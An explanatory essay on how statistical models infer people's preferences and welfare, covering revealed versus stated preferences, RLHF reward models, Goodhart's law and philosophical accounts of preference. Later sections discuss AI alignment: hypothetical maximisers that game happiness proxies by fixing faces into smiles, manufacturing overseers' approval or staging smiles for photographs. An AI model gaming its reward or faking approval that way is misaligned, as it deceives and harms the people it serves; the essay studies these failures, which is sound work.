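# Models of a person's preferences and welfare, and how they can be wrong about the person

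## A person, a model of the person, and a target

In computing and economics, a model of a person is a statistical model fitted to data about the person and used to predict what they will do or to decide what to give them. Video sites use such models to pick the next recommendation. Chatbot companies use them to train chatbots to give answers people like, and economists use them to estimate how car buyers would respond to a lower tax.

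In most of these cases the builder wants to serve something the data do not contain. A company can log clicks, minutes and survey answers, but it has to infer enjoyment and regret from them. The inference can go wrong in more than one way, and some errors do not show up in the figures the company watches.

### Four parts and a late-night viewer

A person's inner state is what they feel, want or believe at a given time. Other people can only infer it, but it affects data such as the person's clicks, ratings and remarks. An analyst fits a learned model to those data. The target is the quantity that a system is built or trained to increase with the model's help.

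The model and the target are easy to confuse. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a thriller will keep someone watching until two in the morning. Given this prediction, a system whose target is viewing time will show the thriller, while a system whose target is the person's rating of their week will withhold it.

Suppose a person watches videos past midnight most nights. They rate the videos highly, but each morning they say they wish they had slept.

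An analyst who has only the viewing log will fit a model in which the viewer prefers another video to sleep at half past midnight, because the viewer keeps choosing the video when they could go to bed. The ratings suggest a different model, of someone who enjoys these videos and would like more of them, though nobody asked the viewer to compare the videos with sleep. An analyst using the morning statements would build a third model, of someone who ranks sleep higher but fails to act on it. Each model can fit its own data perfectly, but they have different implications for what to put on the screen at half past midnight.

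Anyone who pools the data still has to decide how much weight to give one morning remark against a hundred clicks. The remark does not automatically deserve more weight, because a person who is tired at seven o'clock may undervalue the evening, just as they undervalued the morning the night before.

Economists call preferences inferred from people's choices revealed preferences, and preferences that people report stated preferences. The two differ often enough on social media that *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults in the United States, treats the gap as established and examines how to address it. Participants designed news feeds for imagined users with stated values. They thought platforms keep ranking by engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, because it suits the platforms' incentives, and they did not think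 it reflected what users value.

YouTube describes a real case with all four parts in its own account of its recommendation system. The system used clicks as an early signal, but in 2011 the company learned that a click did not mean a person watched much of the video. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click through one video after another of fans talking in their bedrooms. When the company added viewing time as a signal in 2012, views immediately fell by 20 per cent. Viewing time was also an imperfect signal. The account's writer, who spent more than a decade building the system, recalls staying up late watching random videos instead of a language lesson or a cooking tutorial.

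So YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only the time they spend on videos they rate four or five as "valued watchtime". Viewers do not rate everything, so the company trained a model to predict the missing ratings, and it checks the predictions against some real ratings held out of the training. This does not solve the problem of the late-night viewer, who gives the videos four stars, so the hours after midnight still count as valued.

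### Preference, welfare and two kinds of utility

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y", and notes that in ordinary speech the word can also mean favouring something or choosing it. Philosophers disagree about whether the ranking is a pattern in what someone chooses or a state of mind behind the choices.

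Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. It might consist in satisfied preferences, good experience, or something else. A person's experience can also be mixed. A woman in labour may be in great pain and extremely happy, and a smoker may enjoy smoking but despise the habit and worry about their health. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that chatbot makers should offer a mode optimised for users' long-term well-being, which they define as longer-run functioning and life outcomes rather than momentary mood. This definition is deliberately broad and leaves open who decides which outcomes count.

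Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguished two quantities that economists had called "utility", and the distinction applies directly to the late-night viewer. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's decision, which observers infer from choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. Economists had largely dropped Bentham's sense, arguing that nobody can measure feelings and that rational people choose what feels best to them anyway.

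Their counterexample is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the two. His decision utilities for the toasters are equal, but his experienced utilities differ greatly. His gasp when shocked would reveal this difference, but a log of which toaster he uses each morning would not, however long it was.

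Experienced utility comes in several forms. Instant utility is the pleasure or distress of the moment, remembered utility is a person's later judgement of a whole episode, and predicted utility is what the person believes an outcome will feel like. When the late-night viewer gives a video four stars just after it ends, the rating is closest to remembered utility for that one video, and doesn't cover the three hours as a whole or the following morning.

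Kahneman and colleagues wrote that their analysis applies only where a separate value judgement makes experienced utility a relevant criterion. They did not claim that experience is all that matters. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, considers what that value judgement should be. One of the two candidates he suggests is that the measurement must capture every relevant aspect of the experience, which is a demanding condition for a star rating.

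### How a machine learns what someone wants

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that analysts infer rather than observe directly. Examiners, for example, estimate mathematical ability from answers to test questions. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) applies the idea to social media, treating the "value" of a post to the user as the latent variable and the user's reactions as signals of it. For at least one signal, the researchers must already know how likely a user is to value a post given that signal. They ran the method on Twitter for millions of users. The resulting estimates depend on that assumed probability, which the other signals can't check, however many there are.

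A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes for in place of the one that matters, as YouTube optimized for clicks in place of satisfaction. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate how a proxy can mislead with a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will move it out of reach. Refilling the bowl would probably be right if it had held salad.

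In this model, a user has two selves, one that reacts to the item on the screen and one that plans. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next item before the planning self has any say. Longer sessions would reliably mean happier users if there were only a planning self, but with the impulsive self included, a longer session may mean that the user is better or worse off. The platform's only aim is to make users happy, so it can mistakenly treat session length as a measure of happiness without being greedy. The model also assumes that the planning self's preferences are the person's actual ones, which someone who thinks that evenings of idle pleasure belong in a good life could contest.

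A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number, which a system, or a person whom the analyst is modelling, is taken to maximise. For chess it is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Nobody knows what numbers to write down for scrambling an egg. When consequences arrive over time, the standard assumption is that the chooser tries to make the following sum as large as possible on average:

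reward now + β × (reward next period) + β² × (reward in the period after) + …

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from what someone does and looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey it alongside a related, older method from economics. Both methods assume that people are rational, meaning that they maximise expected reward given their beliefs, and both attribute the apparent randomness of behaviour to influences that the observer cannot see. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

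Rawat and Rust contrast this with imitation learning, which copies a person's behaviour without assuming that the behaviour is good for them. An imitation model of the late-night viewer would queue up the next video, but this would not imply anything about whether the viewer wants it. The purpose of inferring a reward is to handle situations outside the data, where there is no behaviour to copy.

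Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual way of fitting chatbots to human judgement. As *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard procedure, it begins with a language model that has already learned to produce text. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r such that

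probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so the comparisons can show that A beats B but not whether either answer helped the reader. In the last step, the engineers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, commonly with a penalty for differing too much from its starting version. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the reward model as a proxy for human preference. The reward model represents what raters thought when they read an answer, before anyone had acted on it, and those raters may not be the people who later use the chatbot.

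Training hard against a proxy risks a problem named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he wrote about monetary policy, where measures had stopped behaving as expected once central banks adopted them as targets. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, report his original version, that a statistical pattern is liable to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern in 1997, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). If a video site ranked everything by stars, creators would learn to ask for stars when viewers feel warmest, and four stars would mean less than before.

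### Misjudged preference, misjudged welfare, failed prediction

A system can make two different mistakes about the late-night viewer. Suppose first that the viewer prefers sleep to the next video but keeps lapsing. A system built on the viewing log then gets the preference wrong, just as the host who refilled the crisps did. Better evidence about what the viewer wants would help, and what the viewer says in the morning may already provide it.

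Suppose instead that the viewer has thought it over and prefers the late nights, believing that they are relaxing and that five hours of sleep is plenty. The system has the preference right, but if the belief is false, the preference is a poor guide to the viewer's welfare, and more evidence about what the viewer prefers will only confirm that preference. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, point out that when people forecast their own experience, they systematically underestimate how far they will get used to a change and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. Correcting for such errors means overruling the person for their own good. Anderson and colleagues try to soften this by making their well-being mode opt-in and letting the user override it.

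Failed prediction is separate from both. A model can predict every choice and still be wrong about the reasons. Suppose the next video is worth 3 to the viewer now and the lost sleep is worth 5 tomorrow. Someone who weights tomorrow by a β of 0.5 values the sleep at 2.5 and presses play. Someone with a β of 0.9 values it at 4.5 and goes to bed, but would press play if the video were worth 6 to them. The log is the same for the short-sighted viewer and the one who loves the videos. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) makes the general point that many pairings of a reward function with a planner (the process, rational or not, that turns rewards into behaviour) can explain the same behaviour.

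The two viewers would act differently if the same loss of 5 came during the video instead of the next day. The short-sighted viewer would weigh 3 against 5 and go to bed, while the one who loves the videos would weigh 6 against 5 and press play. A model that had been right every night could then be wrong about one of them.

A model can also be right about a person's preference and still predict their behavior poorly. If a model correctly ranks sleep first for a viewer who keeps lapsing, but makes no allowance for lapses, it will predict an early bedtime and be wrong most evenings. YouTube's check against held-back survey answers is a good check on prediction. It can show that the model accurately predicts how many stars the viewer would give, but it was not built to find out whether the stars track what the viewer wants or what is good for them.

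Philosophical arguments and mathematical theorems help determine what a model of a person could get right even with unlimited data. Evidence of how far real models fall short comes from studies of measurement, comparisons of a model's predictions with the person's own reports, and trials and records of systems in use.

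## What it would mean for the model to be wrong

An analyst can fit one model of the late-night viewer to the viewing log, another to the ratings and a third to the morning remarks. The analyst needs a standard to judge whether any of them is wrong, and economists and philosophers disagree about what that standard is. Some say it is the viewer's choices, others a state of the viewer's mind, and others what the viewer would want if better informed.

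In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) criticised his colleagues for expecting a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise what they think should be done and describe what they choose. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". A video site that ranks everything by a single learned reward function relies on that function in a similar way. According to Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, most widely used AI systems are based on the assumption that a system that follows people's preferences will also follow their values.

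Suppose a model correctly predicts every choice the viewer makes and every choice the viewer would make in any other situation. No such model exists, but imagining one helps to separate the rival accounts, because they disagree about whether it could still be wrong about what the viewer prefers.

### Preferences as patterns of choice

Older economic theory started from preferences and explained people's choices by their desire for pleasure or satisfaction. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts from choices instead, and treats a preference ordering as a formal representation of them, without reference to motive. Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938, complaining that even the most modern analysis of his day showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He soon accepted utility again, but only as a way of writing down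 a ranking.

If a preference is just a pattern of choice, a model that predicts every choice perfectly cannot be wrong about the person's preferences. An ordinary model can still be wrong, because it is fitted to a log of only the choices the person happened to face. For example, a model fitted to someone's midnight viewing might predict that they would refuse an app that locks the screen at eleven, when in fact they would install it at noon and override it at midnight. A revealed preference theorist can record one ranking for noon and another for midnight, but has no grounds for calling either the real one.

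Choices must also be consistent to form a ranking, and it is hard to tell whether they are. In one of Sen's examples, a host offers a guest a large, a medium and a small apple. The guest would take the large one at home, but takes the medium one to be polite. When the host offers only the medium and the small apple, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples produces both choices, but the guest is following a rule of never taking the biggest. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

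The late-night viewer might have a rule of the same sort, such as never starting the longest film on the menu after midnight. An analyst could make the log consistent by treating a forty-minute film as a different option when it is the longest on offer. But almost any behaviour becomes consistent if the analyst can redescribe the options freely. The analyst needs a reason to prefer one description, and that reason will come from a guess about the viewer's motives. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’*, grants that newer versions of the theory partly escape Sen's criticism, but argues that the criticism still applies outside consumer choice and markets, for instance to people who have no ranking for some pairs of options.

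### Preferences as states of mind

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real features of people. Behaviourism is the opposing view that talk of preferences only redescribes behaviour. They argue that the best theories of decision-making all use preferences and beliefs, and that scientists normally accept whatever their best theories posit, such as electrons, unless they have reason to doubt the theory. Dietrich and List think economists should do the same. An economist can use only choices as evidence and still be a mentalist, just as an archaeologist digs up broken pots to learn how people lived.

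The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines the mental state more specifically. He holds that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they rank options as the person sees them, in light of everything that bears on the choice apart from beliefs and constraints. *What Preferences Really Are (2022)* rejects this account and argues that economists do not need the kind of explicit definition Hausman wants. But they do need to know what a person believes to infer a preference from a choice. If the viewer presses play on a Thursday night thinking that it is Friday, the log shows a film chosen over sleep before work, but the viewer expected to lie in the next morning.

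For a mentalist, the perfect predictor could still be wrong about the reasons for a person's behaviour. Dietrich and List point out that the polite guest may be following a norm, seeking the host's approval, or acting on a complicated ranking in which an apple's value depends on who is present. These explanations can fit the same choices, but they attribute different thoughts and experiences to the guest, whose truthful answer, if asked, would depend on which explanation was correct. Some of them would also lead to different behaviour in new situations, such as when the host leaves the room. The perfect predictor would predict the guest's behaviour correctly in those situations too.

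*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* challenges that remaining difference. Dietrich and List identify mental states largely by what they do, so a preference is a state that moves a person to act. The objection is that hypotheses about such states reduce to hypotheses about which inputs produce which outputs. If so, a predictor of everything the viewer would do and say would leave nothing out. Dietrich and List could reply that they claim only that playing this role is a sign of a preference, and allow that there may be more to it. But a mentalist who relies on this reply has to say what else there is.

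A mathematical proof shows that even perfect prediction of a person's behaviour does not determine the person's rewards. A mentalist will conclude from this that the observer needs other kinds of evidence, while a behaviourist will conclude that there was nothing more to find.

### Preferences as the best interpretation

The philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett each developed a view that falls between these two. Roughly, they held that a person has whatever beliefs and preferences appear in the interpretation that makes the best overall sense of what that person says and does. Davidson's interpreter follows a principle of charity, assuming that people are mostly reasonable and have mostly true beliefs. Lewis, in a line that Dietrich and List quote, said that decision theory sets out the consequences of "well-chosen platitudes about belief, desire, preference, and choice".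 Dennett held that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour, but that two patterns can sometimes fit the same behaviour equally well.

A model that perfectly predicts what a viewer does could still be wrong about the viewer if its builder interprets its predictions poorly. If the viewer complains every morning and has put the charger in the kitchen, it makes more sense to interpret them as wanting to sleep but repeatedly lapsing than as simply preferring videos.

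Sometimes, though, two interpretations fit equally well. The viewer may want sleep and lapse, or may want the videos and grumble in the morning only from tiredness. If both interpretations make equally good sense of everything the viewer would ever do or say, then on this view there is no fact about which is correct, so a model can't be wrong about it. Economists already accept something similar about the size of utility numbers. If 0, 1 and 4 represent someone's choices among gambles, then doubling each number and adding ten gives 10, 12 and 18, which represent those choices equally well. The highest number is four times the middle one in the first set, but one and a half times in the second. Dietrich and List say that most economists would not think it meaningful to ask which ratio is correct.

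A weakness of charitable interpretation is that the interpreter decides what counts as reasonable. Two analysts may disagree about whether staying up late to watch a film is a lapse or a preference because one thinks late nights are foolish and the other loves films.

### Preferences made when someone asks

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people's rankings can depend on the form of the question. They used pairs of gambles with similar average payoffs, one offering a likely small win and the other an unlikely larger win. Many people chose the likely win but put a higher price on the unlikely one. Slovic later argued that people often have no stored ranking and construct one as they answer.

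Choosing can also change what people like. Bloom and Paul (2022), in *Uncomfortable Decisions*, describe a well-supported finding that when people choose between two things they value about equally, they later like the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens even when they choose blind. A video site that keeps offering viewers choices may therefore help create the tastes it records.

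If the viewer has no settled ranking of videos and sleep, they may give conflicting answers to "Play the next episode?" and "Would you like eight hours' sleep?", and neither answer reveals a preference they already had. A model can predict both answers correctly, but it would be wrong to treat either one as the viewer's settled preference.

### Preferences a better-informed person would have

Peter Railton proposed in the 1980s that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead.

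On this account, the model and the person can both be wrong. The perfect predictor would predict that Lonnie will order milk, but that prediction would not show what he should drink. The viewer who believes that five hours of sleep is plenty may be in Lonnie's position. More information does not correct every defect in a person's preferences. Li notes that people also adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. Someone whose friends have all moved away may come to prefer films to company without having any false beliefs about either.

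David Sobel objected that a fully informed person would have to know what many different lives are like from the inside. Some lives feel as they do only because the person living them has never known the alternatives, so nobody could know all of them in this way and compare them fairly. Connie Rosati objected that so much information might change someone to the point where the actual person would have no reason to accept their advice. These objections are much weaker when the viewer only needs to learn how short nights affect people than when the question is how much of a life to spend watching films.

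The five accounts give different verdicts on the model fitted to the viewing log, which ranks the next video above sleep.

| What a preference is | Is the viewing-log model wrong? | Could a perfect predictor be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern of choice | No, at half past midnight, because the viewer presses play | No |
| A state of mind | Yes, if the viewer ranks sleep higher and lapses | Yes |
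| Part of the best interpretation | Yes, if lapsing makes better sense of everything the viewer does and says | Yes, except where the best interpretations tie |
| Something made in answering | Yes, if its builder takes one answer for a standing preference | Yes, in the same way |
| What a better-informed viewer would want | Yes, if that viewer would want to sleep | Yes, and so could the viewer |

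These verdicts affect what an analyst should do next. If preferences are states of mind, asking the viewer at breakfast gives the analyst new evidence. If the viewer constructs preferences while answering, the same question may produce a new preference. If the analyst wants to learn what a better-informed viewer would want, it might be better to tell the viewer about sleep before asking.

### Why a person's word normally settles the matter

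When the viewer says "I would rather have slept", other people usually accept it, partly because the viewer has evidence that nobody else has. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (Lang, 2025) makes this point about AI advisers fitted to individual users. Such an adviser has no access to the user's life outside the conversation, so it should treat what the user says as evidence missing from its other data.

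A statement about what someone wants can also be partly a decision. Someone who says "I want to be the kind of person who is asleep by midnight" is adopting an aim as well as describing one. Lang discusses the philosopher Matthieu Queloz's objection that a personalised language model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Lang answers that the objection succeeds against an adviser that dictates what its user should do, but not against one that leaves the decision to the user. A competent adult may also have a right to choose a bedtime, whether or not they choose well.

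Psychology and philosophy both give reasons to doubt that people always have the better evidence about themselves. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are often wrong even about their current experience. In one example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He looks inward and sincerely denies it, but she may be right. Kahneman and Sugden noted that people also forecast their own feelings badly. In a study by Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues, university teachers expected getting or missing a permanent post to greatly affect their happiness for years, but those who had missed it were about as happy as those who had got it.

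These errors are about feelings and forecasts. A viewer who makes them can still be correct about what they prefer, and still has the right to decide.

### Whether a better predictor could overrule someone

Doctors sometimes have to decide for unconscious patients. Karlan's *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making* describes a hypothetical patient preference predictor, an algorithm that would use a patient's demographic and medical features to predict whether the patient would want a treatment. One argument for such tools is that surrogates, the people who decide on a patient's behalf, have a biased view of what the patient wants.

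Segers (2023), in *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows*, notes that patients can have biased views of themselves too. If bias is a reason to prefer an algorithm to a relative, it might also be a reason to overrule a patient's own considered preference, possibly even when the patient is competent. Segers does not recommend this, which he says would need a much broader debate about what doing good in medicine means.

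Accuracy could not settle that debate, however accurate the predictor. If researchers score a predictor against what patients say they want, it can be more accurate than a relative but not more accurate than the patient, whose answer is the standard. To call it more accurate than a competent patient, someone has to pick a different standard, such as what the patient will say in a year. The predictor might well forecast that better than the patient, which would be a good reason to tell the patient about the forecast. But to act on it against the patient's wishes, a doctor would also have to believe that next year's opinion should count for more than today's.

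Karlan draws on David Brink's distinction between authenticity and prudence. Authenticity means acting on the ideals that a person reflectively and sincerely accepts at the time. Prudence can require the person to give up some of those ideals for ones they will hold later. A model that predicts later satisfaction serves prudence, so someone who cares more about authenticity could accept its forecast and still reject its advice.

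Lang finds a similar conflict in personalised advisers and calls it the Anchoring Problem. Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two models, one of the user as they are and one of the person they want to become, and gives advice meant to bring the user closer to the second. When the user rejects the advice, the adviser can "drop anchor" and hold them to their original values, but it may then ignore a real change of mind. Or it can "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever they now say they value, at the risk of endorsing every lapse.

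Suppose the late-night viewer told such an adviser in January that they wanted to be in bed by eleven, and in March says that they do not care about bedtimes. The adviser may have misunderstood them in January, they may have changed their mind since, or they may still want the early nights and be denying it because they keep failing. "I never cared" suggests a misunderstanding and "I don't care any more" suggests a change of mind, but someone making excuses could say either.

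Lang proposes that the adviser and the user work out together whether the user has lapsed or really changed. The adviser asks what changed, and expects a fuller explanation for a large and sudden change than for a small one with an obvious motive. It treats a feeling of having betrayed oneself as evidence of a lapse, and a feeling of distance from the old ideal as evidence of a real change. If the conversation settles nothing, the adviser leaves its models unchanged. Lang presents these signs as plausible, without data on how reliable they are, and gives a case in which they mislead. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery and believes he is doing wrong, so an adviser that relied on his guilt would wrongly diagnose a lapse.

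A personalised adviser can also become accurate by changing its user. Lang warns that people may defer to a system that seems to know them better than they know themselves, accept a false claim about their values, and then change to fit it. Anyone who checked the model against the user a year later would find it accurate, even though the claim was false at first.

### Choices that change the person choosing

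The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some experiences transformative, such as becoming a parent, emigrating or going to war. People cannot properly imagine the new life in advance, and living it changes what they care about. For a choice like this, the preference a model would need to predict may not exist yet.

Bloom and Paul imagine an AI service that looks up which careers similar people have enjoyed and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose it predicts that a client would rate life as a dentist at +4 and life as a pianist at +2. Both scores could be correct, but training as a dentist would make the client value a dentist's comfortable life, while training as a pianist would make them find a life of music more satisfying and be glad not to be a dentist. The client can't tell from the scores whether life as a dentist would satisfy what they care about now or change what they care about.

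Paul and Bloom disagree about how much this matters. Paul thinks people making such a choice want to imagine each life from the inside, and that numbers cannot replace this. Bloom thinks people would be comfortable relying on the service if they trusted its data and made the final choice themselves. He agrees that happiness is too narrow a measure, but sees no reason why the service could not also report on meaning and purpose. Some evidence suggests, for example, that parents have less pleasant experiences than other people but describe their lives as more meaningful. Both say further research could show what people want from such decisions.

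Whichever of them is right, a system built to target later satisfaction could score well by steering people into the life that makes them easiest to please. The people it had changed would then say it had chosen well.

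## Giving a machine a goal about someone's happiness

An engineer could make happiness the machine's goal instead of later satisfaction, and Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed a way to do this in 2001. Both the dispute over his proposal and later work on the problem are about what such a goal would refer to and how to give it to a machine.

### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

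In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted machines to love people rather than follow rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He thought such rules would fail because rules are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could find the loopholes. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones as basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it.

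Hibbard warned against reducing these values to a single number. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, since their deaths would raise the average. He suggested that the machine instead follow the example of a mother, who values each of her children and puts her effort where it is needed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, criticised the proposal in a draft book chapter. He asked whether a network trained this way would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. If it did, a superintelligence that used the network as its values might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

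In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a person. In a message to Yudkowsky that June, he added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than people.

Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that a program can easily tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels, but labelled examples do not determine which new pictures count as smiles. Suppose there are only ten possible pictures and a person labels six of them. Each of the other four could count as a smile or not, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules agree with every label. For black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side, there are 2^65,536 possible pictures, and the number of possible rules is 2 raised to that number. The rule a learner adopts depends on its inductive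 bias, its built-in tendency to favour some rules over others.

Testing the rule on held-back examples may not reveal that the machine has learned the wrong thing. Yudkowsky retells a story, which he could not trace to a source, about researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified all 100 held-back photographs correctly but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. The researchers' photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

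A rule that fails only on strange cases will do well on ordinary pictures. But a maximiser searches for whatever gets the most reward, and may find it among the strange cases. If a molecular drawing gets as much reward as a person's smile, the maximiser has reason to produce drawings, because they take far fewer resources to make.

### Recognising happiness and being rewarded for it

Hibbard's reply addresses whether a machine can recognise happiness, but much of Yudkowsky's objection is about what the machine is rewarded for. A machine could know that a drawing is not a person and still receive the same reward for both. Under Hibbard's plan, engineers take the recogniser from a simpler machine and fix it in place, so nothing the cleverer machine later learned about drawings and people would change its reward. Hibbard's more accurate recogniser would help only if it produced the reward and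 stayed accurate in situations that nobody had labelled.

A machine that recognised smiles perfectly could still fail to make people happy, because a smile is only a sign of happiness. Yudkowsky imagines a machine with exactly Hibbard's concept of a smile. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work, but once it is powerful enough, it can fix people's faces into permanent smiles. Using voices and body language as well would make happiness harder to fake, but they are also only outward signs.

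By 2004 Hibbard had revised the plan so that the machine would keep relearning how to recognise people and their happiness. Agreement from the people it currently recognised would reinforce what it learned. He thought this would be safer in a changing world than a fixed recogniser. Yudkowsky objected that the machine could then manufacture the agreement, for instance by making things that resemble programmers and approve of whatever is easiest to produce.

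Current language models can explain that a smiley-face sticker is not a happy person, and that a patient may smile to reassure a visitor. This supports Hibbard's prediction about recognition, at least for cases people can describe in words. It does much less to settle the question of reward. Chatbot training usually rewards answers that raters would prefer, so a chatbot can understand happiness very well without its training rewarding anyone's happiness.

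Engineers could use a language model's judgement of a person's happiness as the reward for another system. The judgement would then have to stay accurate while that system searched for whatever raised the reward. The language model's good answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence that its judgement would do so.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that it is hard even to say what the reward should refer to. He considers an idealised person who reasons perfectly about probabilities. This person has a model of the world made up of variables linked by cause and effect, and chooses the action that makes the following as large as possible:

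expected value of U(X), given the action

X is the set of variables in the person's model, U is the value the person puts on them, and the probabilities also come from the person's model.

Most of what people value is latent, meaning that they infer it rather than observe it directly. They receive light and sound, and from these they infer trees, cars and other people's moods. They also care about how these things actually are, so someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than to believe that the friend is happy.

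A machine trying to help a person will have its own model of the world, perhaps a much better one than the person's, and that model may contain nothing that matches the variable the person cares about. If the machine uses the person's model, it may predict badly. If it uses its own, the person's utility function U may be undefined because its inputs are missing. The pointers problem is to find what a person's latent variables correspond to, if anything, in the world or in another model of it.

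Suppose a woman gets a weekly photograph of her mother, who lives in a care home. She assigns a value of 10 to her mother being happy and 0 to her mother being unhappy. She thinks her mother is 90 per cent likely to be happy if she is smiling in the photograph and 30 per cent likely if she is not. (These numbers are invented, and how closely smiles follow mood would have to be measured.) Her expected value is therefore 9 if her mother is smiling and 3 if she is not.

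A machine that maximises the daughter's estimate can therefore gain 6 points by getting her mother to smile for the camera. If the smile is a grimace, nothing the daughter wants has improved. More photographs may not help, because the daughter cares about how her mother feels, and a happy person and an unhappy one can look the same.

In Wentworth's opening example, a machine shows someone pictures of several possible worlds, and the person ranks them. In one world, strangers are being killed in a genocide, but most of the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world about as high as the others. The person ranks worlds low when mass graves appear in the news, so the machine infers that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

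People also care about strangers whom their choices never affect. Suppose someone's values are a sum with one term for each person's happiness. When they choose a birthday present for a friend, they only need to compare how each present would change the friend's term, since the other terms stay the same. They never work out the whole sum, and their choices give no evidence about the terms they cannot influence.

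The machine could ask people to rank its possible actions instead of pictures of the results. But people cannot foresee everything a complicated action will do, and some actions involve things that their model of the world doesn't include. Wentworth gives the example of a premodern thinker trying to assess genetic engineering.

In one extreme case, a person wants ghosts to be happy. The machine must either share the false belief in ghosts or have nothing to make happy. One response is that the wish applies only if ghosts exist, so if there are none, the machine has nothing to do.

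Abram Demski, another researcher on this problem, gives a harder case. He imagines someone who justifies honesty, diligence and much else by saying that they make their ancestors' ghosts happy. If this person learned that ghosts don't exist, they would not know what to do, and they would not trust their own first reaction.

He also gives the example of depression. Many psychologists think it is a group of problems that reinforce one another, though people speak of it as one hidden condition behind a set of symptoms. A machine that modeled the individual problems and their interactions might have no single variable for depression to reduce. The same could be true of happiness.

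### Translating a goal into a new picture of the world

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had studied a similar problem in a single machine that replaces its own picture of the world. An ontology, in his sense, is the set of states or objects in which a model describes the world. A machine built on classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now means.

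One way around this problem is to define the goal by what the machine's sensors receive, since the sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because people who build a machine care about its effects in the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for those effects.

He looks instead for a map from the new ontology to the old one. In his test case, a machine believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

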